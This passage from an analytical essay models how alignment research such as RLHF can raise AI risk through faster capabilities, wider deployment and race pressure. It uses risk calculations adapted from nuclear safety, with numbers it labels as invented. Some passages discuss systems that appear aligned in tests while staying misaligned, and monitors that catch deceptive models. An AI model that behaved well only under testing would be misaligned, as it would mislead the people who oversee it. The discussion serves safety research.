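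Ngo's history of the period supports Habryka's point. ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, a project to let language models browse the web. Several safety researchers had joined that project, apparently persuaded that a model that could look things up would be more honest. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving led work on Sparrow after working on RLHF at OpenAI. So the people most likely to replace one team of safety researchers were often other safety researchers, who could also tell themselves that someone else would do the work.

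The size of τ depends on how many people's decisions change together. If three teams would each have developed RLHF within a few months of one another, one team stopping would have had little effect, but all three stopping might have delayed RLHF much longer. Ngo advises researchers to choose as if they were deciding for a group of people who reason like them. A funder considering a grant could use the shorter delay if other funders will ignore her decision. If they tend to copy her, she should ask how long the work would take to appear without funding from her or them.

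Replaceability reduces the benefits of alignment research as well as the harms. Christiano valued doing RLHF early partly because it let researchers start on harder problems, such as using AI systems to help people judge answers they couldn't check alone. If others would have developed RLHF a year later, his work gave these projects a head start of at most a year. He conceded that the head start was worth less than he had hoped. The follow-up methods worked poorly on GPT-3 and needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have worked on something else in the meantime.

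### Sharing credit among many causes

Christiano also objected that too many factors could be credited with a $10 billion effect. OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, Google's decision not to build large language models sooner, and the surprising success of the transformer (the design behind modern language models) all affected investment. He thought that crediting each with an effect that large would explain far more variation in investment than there was.

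He later noticed a mistake in this argument. When causes are independent, their variances add up, and a variance is the square of an effect's typical size. If AI investment typically differs from expectations by $100 billion, then

100 × ($10 billion)² = ($100 billion)²

so there is room for 100 separate causes that each move investment by $10 billion, up or down. An effect of that size would explain only 1 per cent of the variance.

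Credit can also add up to more than the total impact when causes depend on each other. A commenter gave the example of a company with two founders, neither of whom would have started it alone. Each can claim all of the company's impact, so their claims add up to twice that impact. The same may be true of ChatGPT. If it needed RLHF, a strong underlying model and an easy-to-use chat page, removing any one of them could have eliminated most of its impact.

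A funder deciding on one grant should use the full difference the grant makes to when things happen, even if other causes were also necessary. But she can't add these figures across her grants to find their combined effect, because she would count the same weeks several times.

### Whether small gains compound

A small speed-up might also grow with time. Conjecture, an AI safety company, argues in its post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that a slight increase in progress on an exponential curve can bring catastrophe forward significantly. In the comments, Conjecture gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of investment now. If that investment grew by 20 per cent a year, it would reach about $12 billion after a decade.

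Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that this growth doesn't change the date. If capability C grows exponentially, so that

dC/dt = kC

then a one-off improvement brings every later level forward by the time the field would have needed to make that improvement itself. Suppose capability doubles every year and a technique raises it by 5 per cent. The field would have gained that 5 per cent in just under four weeks, so all later developments arrive just under four weeks early, whether the danger is two years away or ten. Conjecture's graph showed a much larger effect because the "small" jump in it was roughly a full doubling.

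Faster growth changes the answer, as another commenter suspected. If AI helps to build better AI, each improvement may make the next one easier to find. A simple version is

dC/dt = kC²

In this case capability becomes infinite after a finite time, which no real system could do, but the equation can still describe growth that keeps speeding up. The time left is 1/(kC), so a 5 per cent improvement divides it by 1.05. That saves about 25 weeks when ten years are left, but only about five weeks when two years are left. Early gains matter more in this model, so a funder who expects AI to speed up its own development should worry more about small contributions made long in advance.

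A researcher at AI Impacts reported in the same discussion that large advances in AI and other technologies didn't seem to change the percentage rate of later progress. That fits Shah's exponential better than it fits accelerating growth. The researcher called the work very preliminary, with a small and probably incomplete dataset. Much of the data also came from before AI could contribute to AI research.

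### Turning weeks into risk

To compare lost time with an alignment benefit, a funder needs to express both as changes in risk. Suppose each lost year of preparation multiplies total risk by exp(g), so that losing t years multiplies it by exp(gt). If the technique also cuts risk by a fraction f, the two effects cancel when

(1 − f) × exp(gt) = 1

which gives a break-even cut of

f = 1 − exp(−gt)

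A g of 0.5 means that losing a year raises risk by about 65 per cent. This is an assumed value, so the table also includes a lower and a higher one:

| Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Cut needed if g = 0.1 | Cut needed if g = 0.5 | Cut needed if g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 weeks | 0.8% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 8 weeks | 1.5% | 7.4% | 14.3% |
| 16 weeks | 3.0% | 14.3% | 26.5% |

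If g is 0.5 and Christiano's guess about his own work is right, that work needs only a tiny safety benefit to justify it. At the same g, if RLHF caused all of Habryka's 16 weeks of acceleration, RLHF would have to cut total risk by about a seventh.

Differences of this size could change a funding decision. If c stays at 0.5 in the running example, the technique leaves total risk about 6 per cent below the baseline. With g at 0.5, losing about seven weeks would cancel that benefit. Christiano's whole range for ChatGPT is below seven weeks, and Habryka's is above it. A funder who has already raised c to 0.55 because dangerous AI will arrive sooner shouldn't also apply this multiplier, since that would count the same effect twice.

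### How much a lost year matters

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks losing time is very harmful because researchers can do some alignment work only in sequence. In his simplified example, alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. Many people can share 900 of them, but the other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help. If powerful AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for those projects, so alignment fails even if that research also completes all 900 of the shareable years.

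The example can help with choosing g. Suppose powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 16 and 36 years from now, and arrives safely only if the 25-year projects are finished. The chance that it arrives before they are finished is 45 per cent. Bringing its arrival forward by a year raises that chance to 50 per cent, so g is about 0.1. If the range were only 24 to 28 years, bringing it forward by a year would double the chance from 25 to 50 per cent, and g would be about 0.7. Lost time matters most when safety work is likely to finish at about the time powerful AI arrives.

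These numbers depend on how much of the work is sequential. A reply to Conjecture's post disputed Soares's view that alignment needs more sequential work than capability research does, and said Soares had offered no real evidence for it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason for concern that applies even without 25-year projects. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study or use models at each level of capability, so they will probably have made less safety progress by the time the next level arrives. Legislation and international agreements also take time, and better models can't speed them up much.

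Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give the opposing argument. Researchers may need advanced models to learn how such models fail, and may be able to use them for some of the research. Slower AI progress would then slow safety research too. Losing a month would still do harm, but less than if safety research moved at the same pace whatever models were available.

#### Progress stored up for later

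Christiano argues that delaying progress now can make it faster later, an effect AI researchers call an overhang. If developers avoid RLHF, people will underestimate what their models can do and spend less on AI, while computers keep improving. When people discover their mistake, they will raise spending quickly, and capability will jump. He would prefer that the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers would then have less room to scale up suddenly. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the view that fast progress now makes later progress smoother, and therefore safer, among the usual objections to a slowdown.

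He also thinks that time close to dangerous systems is more valuable than time long before them, because researchers can study realistic failures and more people take the problem seriously. In a reply on Conjecture's post, he gave an example in which making AI look a year more advanced today brings powerful AI forward by only half a year. The world loses a year now and gains half a year later. If the later time is twice as valuable, the gain equals the loss and g is zero. If it is three times as valuable, g is negative, and the speed-up makes the world safer.

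The estimates of 1 to 4 weeks and 8 to 16 weeks are for how much sooner powerful AI arrives, so they already account for any later slowdown that offsets the earlier speedup. A funder who accepts Christiano's argument should lower g and leave the number of weeks unchanged.

Conjecture objects that no clear line separates using up an overhang from discovering new capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets better answers by asking a model to reason step by step. Conjecture says a small circle of users knew the method for years before AI companies began training models to use it, and that this delay slowed progress considerably. Christiano thought the delay had almost no effect, since the method became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it.

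Ngo's broader criticism is that safety researchers have used the overhang argument to defend speeding up algorithms, investment and public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. If people speed up every input, nothing is left to limit it. Hardware was the best remaining candidate, but investors have since put large sums into it. Ngo recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that faster progress on algorithms would prevent a hardware overhang, and then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. Some safety researchers now also think that software improvements alone could abruptly accelerate progress, in which case a chip shortage wouldn't provide much protection.

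The strength of Christiano's argument also depends on the date. He thinks faster progress was probably good for safety until around GPT-3 and probably bad afterwards, though he said he might later decide that even the progress of 2023 had helped. Conjecture would put the change at around GPT-2. So by early 2023, both thought g was probably positive and disagreed mainly about its size. If time close to danger is the most valuable, losing a week in 2026 probably does more harm than losing one in 2019, and less time remains to get any of it back.

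### Projects without a famous product

Most alignment projects never lead to anything like ChatGPT, so a funder has no obvious event from which to count weeks. Another reply to Conjecture offers a rough method for estimating the average harm from speeding up capabilities, as a share of the average safety benefit:

harm / benefit = A × B × C

A is safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which the reply puts at 1 to 10 per cent. B is how much a safety researcher speeds up capabilities compared with someone working on them directly, which the reply puts at 10 per cent. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month, which the reply puts at 10. Multiplying the three gives a harm of 1 to 10 per cent of the benefit. The commenter's own estimate was nearer 1 per cent, partly because chips, products and newly trained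 staff also drive AI progress.

B matters most in this disagreement. The commenter thought many people in AI safety would put B at about 1, which would raise the harm to between 10 and 100 per cent of the benefit. For the most useful alignment work, some seemed to put it at 10, which would make the harm at least equal to the benefit. The method also assumes that the safety research works. If it doesn't, even a low B leaves some harm and no benefit to offset it.

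A funder should therefore choose B separately for each project. A low value might suit a study of failures in deliberately misaligned models. Ngo would use a high value for research that automates alignment work, which can also speed up capability research. Avoiding every project with a high B would also harm safety work. The commenter guessed that giving up 30 per cent of safety topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30 per cent, because researchers crowded into the remaining topics would get in each other's way.

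## Calculating the net change in risk

The funder now has estimates, mostly ranges, of how a technique would change alignment, capability, deployment and race pressure. To judge the project, she has to combine them into a net effect, which is the total risk with the research minus the total risk without it, accounting for every parameter the research changes. If the net effect is negative, the research makes the catastrophe less likely.

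### The procedure

She adds one event to the risk model, "the research succeeds", and draws an arrow from it to every parameter that success would change. For each arrow she writes down two values, one for a world where the research succeeds and one for a world where it doesn't. Then she calculates R for both worlds and subtracts:

net effect = R(with success) − R(without success)

The running example has four arrows:

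| Parameter | Without success | With success |
|---|---|---|
| m, system misaligned | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| c, dangerous capability reached | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| d, wide deployment | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| r, race pressure cuts checks | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| R, total risk | 0.02364 | 0.02438 |

The net effect is +0.00074, or 3 per cent of the baseline. Oversight (o) and uncaught flaws (x) have no arrow, which amounts to estimating that the research has exactly zero effect on them. The funder should have a reason for each arrow she omits as well as for each one she draws.

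Reactor operators do similar tracing before they change a plant. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (RG 1.174, 2018), they identify which parts of the risk model the change would affect. If the model doesn't cover an effect, they must extend the model or assess the effect in words. The AI funder faces the same problem because the invented model leaves out obedience to a malicious principal.

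An arrow means that one thing causes another, which is a stronger claim than that the two are correlated. A company that releases a model widely probably believes the model is safe, so wide release is some evidence that m is low. Forcing the company to release the model would not lower m. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a mathematical framework, do-calculus, for predicting the effects of interventions like this one. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, describes it as one of the tools that AI risk modellers can borrow.

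Paying for research doesn't guarantee that it succeeds. If a grant raises the chance of success from s₀ to s₁, then

net effect of the grant = (s₁ − s₀) × net effect of success

A grant that raises a project's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.5 has a net effect of 0.3 × 0.00074, or about +0.0002. Doubts about whether the project will work therefore shrink its net effect but can't change the sign.

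### When a technique only seems to work

That formula holds only if failed research changes nothing. But a technique could make a model more useful and better behaved in tests without making it less misaligned. Developers would then act as if the technique had worked, so c, d and r would rise to 0.55, 0.75 and 0.3 while m stayed at 0.2. Total risk would be 0.03638, 54 per cent above the baseline.

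Even a small chance of this outcome can decide the matter. Take the more hopeful version of the running example, in which the technique also improves monitoring and lowers o to 0.25. Real success then lowers total risk by 0.00126. Suppose the project has a 50 per cent chance of real success, a 40 per cent chance of changing nothing and a 10 per cent chance of seeming to work:

0.5 × (−0.00126) + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.01274 = +0.00064

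The project raises expected risk by almost 3 per cent of the baseline, even though real success is five times as likely as false success. For the project to leave expected risk unchanged, real success would have to be about ten times as likely. A project with smaller side effects would need a much lower ratio, because false success does its damage through those effects.

### A shortcut for screening

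A funder with fifty proposals may want a rough figure before she calculates anything in full. She can multiply each parameter's Fussell-Vesely importance by its proportional change and add up the results:

change in R / R ≈ sum of [FV(p) × change in p / p]

| Parameter | Fussell-Vesely | Proportional change | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.75 | −50% | −37% |
| c | 1 | +10% | +10% |
| d | 1 | +25% | +25% |
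| r | 0.24 | +50% | +12% |
| Sum | | | +10% |

The exact answer is +3 per cent. The shortcut misses because each importance score describes the model at its baseline, before anything else has moved. Once m has halved and r has risen, the chance that at least one route leads to catastrophe has fallen by a quarter, from 0.0788 to 0.0591. The increases in c and d then multiply a smaller risk:

1.10 × 1.25 × 0.75 = 1.03

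*The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* (Borgonovo, 2012) shows how to close such gaps. The analyst adds a correction for every pair of parameters that change together, then for every group of three, and so on. For fault trees and similar models the series ends, and the final total is exact. In the running example the estimate is +9.6 per cent with no corrections, +3.6 after correcting for pairs and +3.1 after also correcting for groups of three. The largest correction, about −9 points, is for the pair m and d, because wider deployment does less harm when fewer systems are misaligned.

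Corrections like that one are negative when two parameters on the same route move in opposite directions, so the shortcut tends to make projects that lower their target parameter and raise another look riskier than they are. It makes projects look safer than they are when several harmful changes multiply one another. A result of +10 per cent is close enough to zero that the funder should do the full calculation, but +80 or −60 per cent would usually be safe to act on.

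Reactor analysts have a formal version of this sum, called the differential importance measure. *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making* (Borgonovo and Apostolakis, 2001) describes it as a tool for proposed changes that affect several basic events at once. The measure divides each parameter's contribution by the sum of all the contributions. In the running example, the scores are −3.88 for m, 1.04 for c, 2.60 for d and 1.24 for r, which add up to 1. Borgonovo (2007) found, in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures*, that any group's score is the sum of its members' scores, so an analyst can score a group without running the model again. The three harmful side effects (c, d and r) together score 4.88.

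These shares are hard to interpret when gains and losses nearly cancel, because the analyst is dividing by a number close to zero. A funder would do better to keep the contributions in percentage points. The measure is still useful for showing that anyone who sorts projects by Fussell-Vesely assumes, perhaps without noticing, that each project changes its target by the same percentage. It ranks parameters exactly as Fussell-Vesely does if they all change by the same percentage, but differently if they all change by the same absolute amount. In the invented model, c and d then drop from the top to fourth and fifth.

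Borgonovo and Smith (2012) point out in *Importance measures with finite changes* that most importance measures also suit either very small changes or drastic ones, such as the complete failure of a component. Halving m is a change between these extremes.

### Combined changes at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, like its advisory committee, prefers to recalculate the risk rather than rely on importance scores. It knows of no widely accepted importance measure for a whole group.

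When the operator of a nuclear plant bundles several changes into one request, the regulator considers the net change in risk. If every change lowers risk, a qualitative argument may be enough for some or all of them. If any change raises risk, the operator has to quantify each change's effect separately and address its uncertainty. An alignment project that raises other AI risks as a side effect is like the second kind of bundle, so a qualitative argument for its benefits wouldn't meet this standard.

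A good total isn't sufficient either. The agency doesn't want a bundle to turn a minor contributor into a significant one, or to create significant new combinations of failures. It also won't let an operator offset higher risk from likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with improvements that matter only in unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. The running example would probably fail the first test even if it slightly reduced total risk, because the race route goes from a third as likely as the misalignment route to equally likely. If the technique also made systems more obedient to people who want to cause a catastrophe, it could fail the test for new combinations.

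The comparison is limited because a plant operator chooses every change in its bundle and can drop a bad one. Alignment researchers don't decide how widely companies deploy their AI systems, so they can't remove that change from the bundle.

### How wrong the estimates can be

The running example puts total risk 3 per cent above the baseline, but small errors in the inputs could reverse the sign. One way to see this is to shrink all three harmful side effects together by a factor k, leaving m at 0.1:

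c = 0.5 + 0.05k, d = 0.6 + 0.15k, r = 0.2 + 0.1k

Total risk equals the baseline when k is about 0.93, so the project lowers risk if its side effects are less than about 93 per cent as large as the funder assumed. Nobody can estimate race pressure or deployment to within 7 per cent, so this calculation cannot establish whether the project raises or lowers risk.

She can also find the break-even value of each parameter by itself:

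| Parameter | Assumed value | Break-even if it is the only side effect | Break-even if the others are as assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| d | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| r | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

Each side effect is already past its break-even value when the others are included. The first column of break-even values considers each one separately. Deployment alone would have to become almost certain to cancel the benefit, and race pressure alone would have to more than double. A funder who checked the side effects one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

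To decide which estimate to improve, she can vary one parameter at a time across its plausible range while keeping the rest at their assumed values. The ranges for d and r below come from the evidence on risk compensation. The range for m and the top of the range for c are invented.

| Parameter | Range | Net effect at the low end | Net effect at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 0.05 to 0.15 | −22% | +29% |
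| d | 0.60 to 0.96 | −18% | +32% |
| r | 0.15 to 0.32 | −22% | +7% |
| c | 0.50 to 0.60 | −6% | +13% |

How well the technique works and how much deployment responds matter most here. Capability matters least, although it is the side effect researchers can measure most easily. Different ranges would change this order, so the funder should redo the table for each project.

Jackson and colleagues warn that conclusions can shift a good deal when modellers vary poorly known inputs over plausible values. They suggest building several models and comparing them, since two models may give different estimates of the risk but the same answer about which of three interventions is best. Such a match would help a funder rank projects, but it wouldn't show whether the lowest-ranked project reduces risk at all.

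### What would have happened otherwise

Adjusting for replaceability can distort the result if the adjustment covers only the harms or only the benefits. Suppose a researcher thinks that competitors would soon have produced about half of the harm anyway, so he halves the side effects. With c at 0.525, d at 0.675, r at 0.25 and m still at 0.1, total risk is 19 per cent below the baseline. But the same competitors would probably have produced some of the benefit too. If he also halves the fall in m, so that m falls only to 0.15, total risk is 3 per cent above the baseline.

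Halving is a crude correction in any case. It is safer to describe the world without the project in full and calculate its total risk:

| Without the project | R without it | R with it | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 0.02364 | 0.02438 | +3% |
| There is an even chance that others produce the same technique | 0.02401 | 0.02438 | +2% |
| Others produce an equally successful product that is no better aligned | 0.03638 | 0.02438 | −33% |
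| Others achieve the same alignment without the commercial success | 0.01482 | 0.02438 | +64% |

The percentages compare the two totals in each row. In the second row, the funder averages the total risks in two possible worlds, 0.02364 and 0.02438. Averaging their parameters instead would give 0.02441, which is higher than the risk in either world.

The last two rows show that the benefit and the harm don't always deserve the same discount, but both discounts have to assume the same account of what would have happened otherwise. Paul Christiano argued that supervised training might have made a chatbot about as successful as one trained with RLHF. If that chatbot would have been less well aligned, RLHF belongs in the third row and looks very good. If quieter research would have improved alignment just as much without starting a commercial boom, RLHF belongs in the fourth. Further tests of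 RLHF can't settle which row is right, because the technique and its actual effects are the same in both.

### Counting one effect twice

A single change can also affect the model through several arrows. Suppose the funder expects a technique to bring dangerous AI forward by eight weeks. She raises c from 0.5 to 0.55, because developers are more likely to reach dangerous capability within the period she is considering. She raises d from 0.6 to 0.66, because a system that arrives sooner has longer to spread. Then she multiplies total risk by 1.08 to account for eight weeks of lost preparation, assuming that a lost year raises risk by about 65 per cent.

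| Entries for the same eight weeks | Total risk, with m at 0.1 | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.01630 | 31% lower |
| Capability and deployment | 0.01793 | 24% lower |
| Capability, deployment and lost weeks | 0.01937 | 18% lower |

Each entry sounds reasonable by itself, but together they remove 13 points of benefit that a single entry would have left in place.

One remedy is to add an event, "dangerous AI arrives sooner", between the research and the parameters, and count the eight weeks only there. The funder then decides how much harm the eight weeks do in total, and the factors on the arrows leaving this event must multiply to that amount. To test whether a rise in d needs its own entry, she can imagine that the arrival date stayed the same. If companies would still deploy the system more widely, because customers like it or regulators accept it, the rise is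 a separate effect.

Benefits can also be counted twice. A monitoring tool that catches deceptive systems before release might be counted once as better oversight and again as a lower chance of misalignment, even though the tool detects deception and doesn't prevent it.

### Parameters that move together

So far the calculation has treated the six parameters as independent once the funder knows whether the research succeeded. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence and that this assumption is rarely justified. Touzet and colleagues also found that published estimates tend to leave out dependencies between events.

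The chance of disaster can depend heavily on whether safety techniques fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, where disaster requires all ten to fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if the techniques always fail together.

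In the running example, even a milder dependence changes whether the project raises or lowers risk. Suppose half of the possible developers are hurried, with m at 0.3 and o at 0.45, and half are careful, with m at 0.1 and o at 0.15. The averages are still 0.2 and 0.3, but misalignment and weak oversight now tend to occur in the same company, which raises the baseline risk from 0.02364 to 0.02805. If the technique halves m for both kinds of developer and has the same side effects as before, total risk becomes 0.02738. The project lowers risk by 2 per cent instead of raising it by 3 per cent, because the misalignment route accounts for more of the baseline risk than a calculation from the averages would give.

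Dependence between parameters on different routes matters much less. If o and r rise and fall together while m stays constant, the baseline hardly changes, since either route is enough to cause a catastrophe.

A funder can't model every dependence between parameters. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the six here make 15 pairs and ten would make 45. Jackson and colleagues add that the numbers needed to describe a link may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including it. Modeling the success event takes comparatively little work, because it needs only one new value for each parameter the research changes. After that, the funder could include only dependencies between parameters in the same route, where an error matters most.

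#### Why importance measures for dependent parts fall short

Reliability engineers have built importance measures for systems whose parts don't fail independently, and it would be convenient if one could replace the two-world calculation. In *A variance-based importance index for systems with dependent components*, Arriaza, Navarro and colleagues (2024) model the dependence between parts using a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. They score each part by the share of the variation in the system's lifetime that is predictable from that part's lifetime alone.

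A measure based on prediction is useful for forecasting a breakdown, but a factor can predict failure without causing it. Wide deployment might be a good predictor of catastrophe because hurried companies deploy widely and also neglect oversight. The measure would then attribute to deployment some of the risk that weak oversight causes. A law restricting deployment would leave oversight as weak as before.

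The part whose failure best predicts a system's failure may not be the part whose improvement would help most, even when the parts fail independently. Hellmich (2018), in *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures*, compares a score based on the covariance between a part's failure and the system's failure with one based on how much a small improvement in the part would help the system. In his example, the system works as long as two of its three parts do. When the parts have reliabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the two scores rank them in opposite orders. He recommends the second score for deciding where to spend money on improvements.

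Even that score only measures the effect of changing one part at a time. A funder can't learn from it that improving m will also raise d, because whoever builds the model has to add that link as an arrow, based on evidence about companies.

### Feedback loops

Some side effects, such as wider deployment and race pressure, reinforce each other. A company that releases a better model puts pressure on its rivals, and the rivals' releases push the company to deploy its next model more widely.

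The risk model with its success event is a small Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each event's probability depends on the events pointing to it. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop of arrows. Jackson and colleagues list this among the limits of a method that uses such networks to decide when AI risk is too high.

A time-sliced network avoids the problem by giving every parameter a separate copy for each year. An arrow runs from deployment in the first year to race pressure in the second, and another from race pressure in the second year to deployment in the third. No arrow points back in time, so there is no loop.

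Suppose a technique lowers m to 0.1 and raises d to 0.75 directly, and leaves c at 0.5. Suppose also that each 0.1 of extra deployment adds 0.05 to r the following year, and each 0.1 of extra race pressure adds 0.04 to d the year after that. The table recalculates R with each year's values:

| Year | d | r | R | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.01853 | 22% lower |
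| 2 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 0.02125 | 10% lower |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.275 | 0.02210 | 7% lower |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.02267 | 4% lower |
| 5 | 0.786 | 0.29 | 0.02285 | 3% lower |

The values then settle, with d just under 0.79 and total risk still about 3 per cent below the baseline. A funder who looked only at the first year would expect roughly eight times the lasting benefit.

The result depends heavily on the strengths of the two links, which are invented numbers. If both links were twice as strong, d would reach its maximum of 1, r would reach 0.6, and total risk would end up 87 per cent above the baseline. Jackson and colleagues consider such time-indexed models technically feasible but warn that they need many more parameters and bring a lot more uncertainty. A funder without evidence about the links could use such a model to find out how strong they would have to be to change her decision, but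 shouldn't treat its output as a forecast.

An alternative is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many companies and users responding to each other. The simplest option is to keep the one-period model and update it often, as companies reveal how they respond. The workshop's participants worried that even this might be difficult, because they thought risk modelling had too few resources to keep up with the technology.

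## Choosing between projects once side effects are counted

Suppose the funder can pay for only one of two projects. Project A, the technique from the running example, halves m, the chance that a system is misaligned, but also raises capability, deployment and race pressure. Project B is a narrower technique that cuts m by 15 per cent, from 0.2 to 0.17, and changes nothing else.

If she scores each project by its target parameter alone, A looks much better, because it appears to remove 37 per cent of total risk and B only 11 per cent. Once she counts the side effects, A raises total risk to 3 per cent above the baseline, so B is the better choice.

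The ranking changes again if A comes with a limit on deployment, such as a licence condition, that holds d at 0.6. Capability and race pressure still rise, but total risk is well below what is possible with B.

| Choice | m | c | d | r | Total risk R | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.02438 | 3% higher |
| B | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02099 | 11% lower |
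| A with the limit | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.01950 | 17.5% lower |

She can be more confident that B beats A without the limit than that A raises risk. A would no longer raise risk if its side effects were 7 per cent smaller than she assumed, but it would beat B only if they were about a third smaller. B's estimated benefit also depends on her guess that it has no side effects. If B raised d from 0.6 to 0.68, its whole benefit would disappear.

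### Four decision rules

Most people who argue about side effects don't calculate a total. They use simpler rules, which give different answers for A and B.

#### Avoiding capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capability, and advise the more cautious ones to avoid capability gains altogether. A funder who followed the stricter advice would choose B. She would reject A even with the limit, because c still rises, and so would give up the largest available reduction in risk.

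The stricter rule is easy to apply because it requires only before-and-after tests of a model, but those tests don't measure any rise in deployment or race pressure.

Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that some safety research needs more capable models. They reply that the rest of the field will build those models anyway, and that safety researchers can work on the many neglected problems in the meantime. They also doubt that a team with good motives improves safety more by racing ahead than by spending the same resources on safety research.

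Paul Christiano objects to the rule because he fears that a safety community that avoided everything useful might do no engineering at all, and would then be badly prepared to implement its more ambitious ideas. Some of those ideas, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, build directly on RLHF. Fixing a fault in real systems also usually makes them more useful, so the rule excludes much of the work from which researchers learn most.

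Without the limit, practice alone would justify A only if what researchers learned improved oversight enough to lower o from 0.3 to about 0.22, which would make A match B. That seems a lot to expect from one project. The argument was probably stronger in 2017, when few people had trained a model on human feedback, than it is now that AI companies do so routinely. Christiano doesn't think RLHF work is automatically worthwhile, and wants each project to address an important failure.

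#### Comparing alignment with acceleration

The post *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging a technique by how much it improves the chance of success relative to how much it speeds up AI. It describes RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capability technique, and criticises it for having a poor ratio. The post argues that RLHF helps a great deal with the alignment companies need to sell a product, but much less with the alignment needed to stop a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, from killing everyone.

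A funder can calculate a version of this ratio by measuring both sides as changes in total risk. Halving m reduces total risk by 0.00882. A's side effects then add back 0.00956, so its ratio is 0.92. With the limit on deployment, they add back 0.00468, and the ratio is 1.9. B has no harmful side effects, so its ratio is infinite.

But the ratio does not measure how much risk a project removes. A tiny project, C, that cut m by 1 per cent with no side effects would also have an infinite ratio, although it would lower total risk by only 0.7 per cent. If the funder ranked projects by ratio, C would tie with B, which removes 15 times as much risk, and rank above A with the limit, which removes more than 20 times as much.

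A funder is usually short of money or researchers, so she should compare projects by their net effects per dollar. The ratio of safety to acceleration would be the right measure if the world could tolerate only a fixed amount of acceleration, because she would then want the most safety per unit of acceleration. Guest and colleagues also recommend work with a high ratio, though theirs is the ratio of risk reduction to usefulness, and they point out that the best opportunities run out. A funder with a large budget may eventually find that the best remaining project has a fairly low ratio.

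Many people also calculate the ratio from amounts of research progress, without converting them into risk. A ratio of two units of alignment progress to one unit of capability progress means little until someone decides how much harm a unit of capability progress does relative to the benefit of a unit of alignment progress. The funder can then subtract the harm from the benefit and use the net effect.

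#### Refusing the "more alignment than capability" defence

Researchers sometimes defend a project by saying it advances capability but advances alignment more. Nate Soares rejects this defence in *a note about differential technological development*. He thinks most such projects do more harm than good, because they use up time that sequential alignment work needs. A funder who agreed with him would choose B and usually refuse A, even with the limit.

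She can use the net-effect calculation to find how much lost time would have to raise risk for this to be right. To avoid counting capability twice, she returns c to 0.5 and counts A's effect on capability only as lost weeks. Before she adds those weeks, A with the limit leaves total risk 25 per cent below the baseline. If a lost year raises risk by about 65 per cent, B is better only if A brings powerful AI forward by more than about 18 weeks. If a lost year nearly triples the risk, the threshold falls to about nine weeks.

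Those are long delays for one project to cause, so she would need an unusual view of A or of lost time to reach Soares's answer by calculation. She might still adopt his rule if she thought people who use this defence tend to exaggerate their benefits.

Soares makes an exception for some theoretical research into how minds and goal-directed systems work. This research might also advance capabilities, but he thinks it is worth doing on balance, as long as researchers don't publish large advances that are especially likely to bring powerful AI sooner.

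#### What each rule recommends

| Rule | A | B | A with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid capability gains | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Ratio of benefit to harm | 0.92 | Infinite | 1.9 |
| Net effect on total risk | +3% | −11% | −17.5% |
| Refuse the "more alignment than capability" defence | Reject | Accept | Usually reject |

Of the four rules, only the net effect favours project A with the limit over project B. It accounts for deployment, race pressure and the size of the benefit. It also needs the most guesses, so it is the easiest to skew towards a favourite project. A funder could choose by net effect but ask for better evidence whenever a simpler rule gives a different answer. In this case, she would want good evidence that the limit will hold.

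### Changing a project instead of dropping it

#### Narrowing the goal

Researchers can sometimes pursue the part of a goal that matters for safety and leave out the part that mainly adds capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness, which combines accuracy, calibration and honesty. A calibrated model is as confident as it should be, and an honest one reports what it internally represents as true. Accuracy is a general capability, so they advise researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

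The narrower method may spread more slowly. Customers pay for accurate answers, so a company has less reason to adopt a technique that makes its model more honest but no better at its job. A smaller side effect on deployment could therefore come with a smaller fall in m.

#### Restricting who sees the results

Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could share some findings only with people working on safeguards for powerful AI. In 2023 they named the UK's AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, among the organisations that had shown some intention of helping with this.

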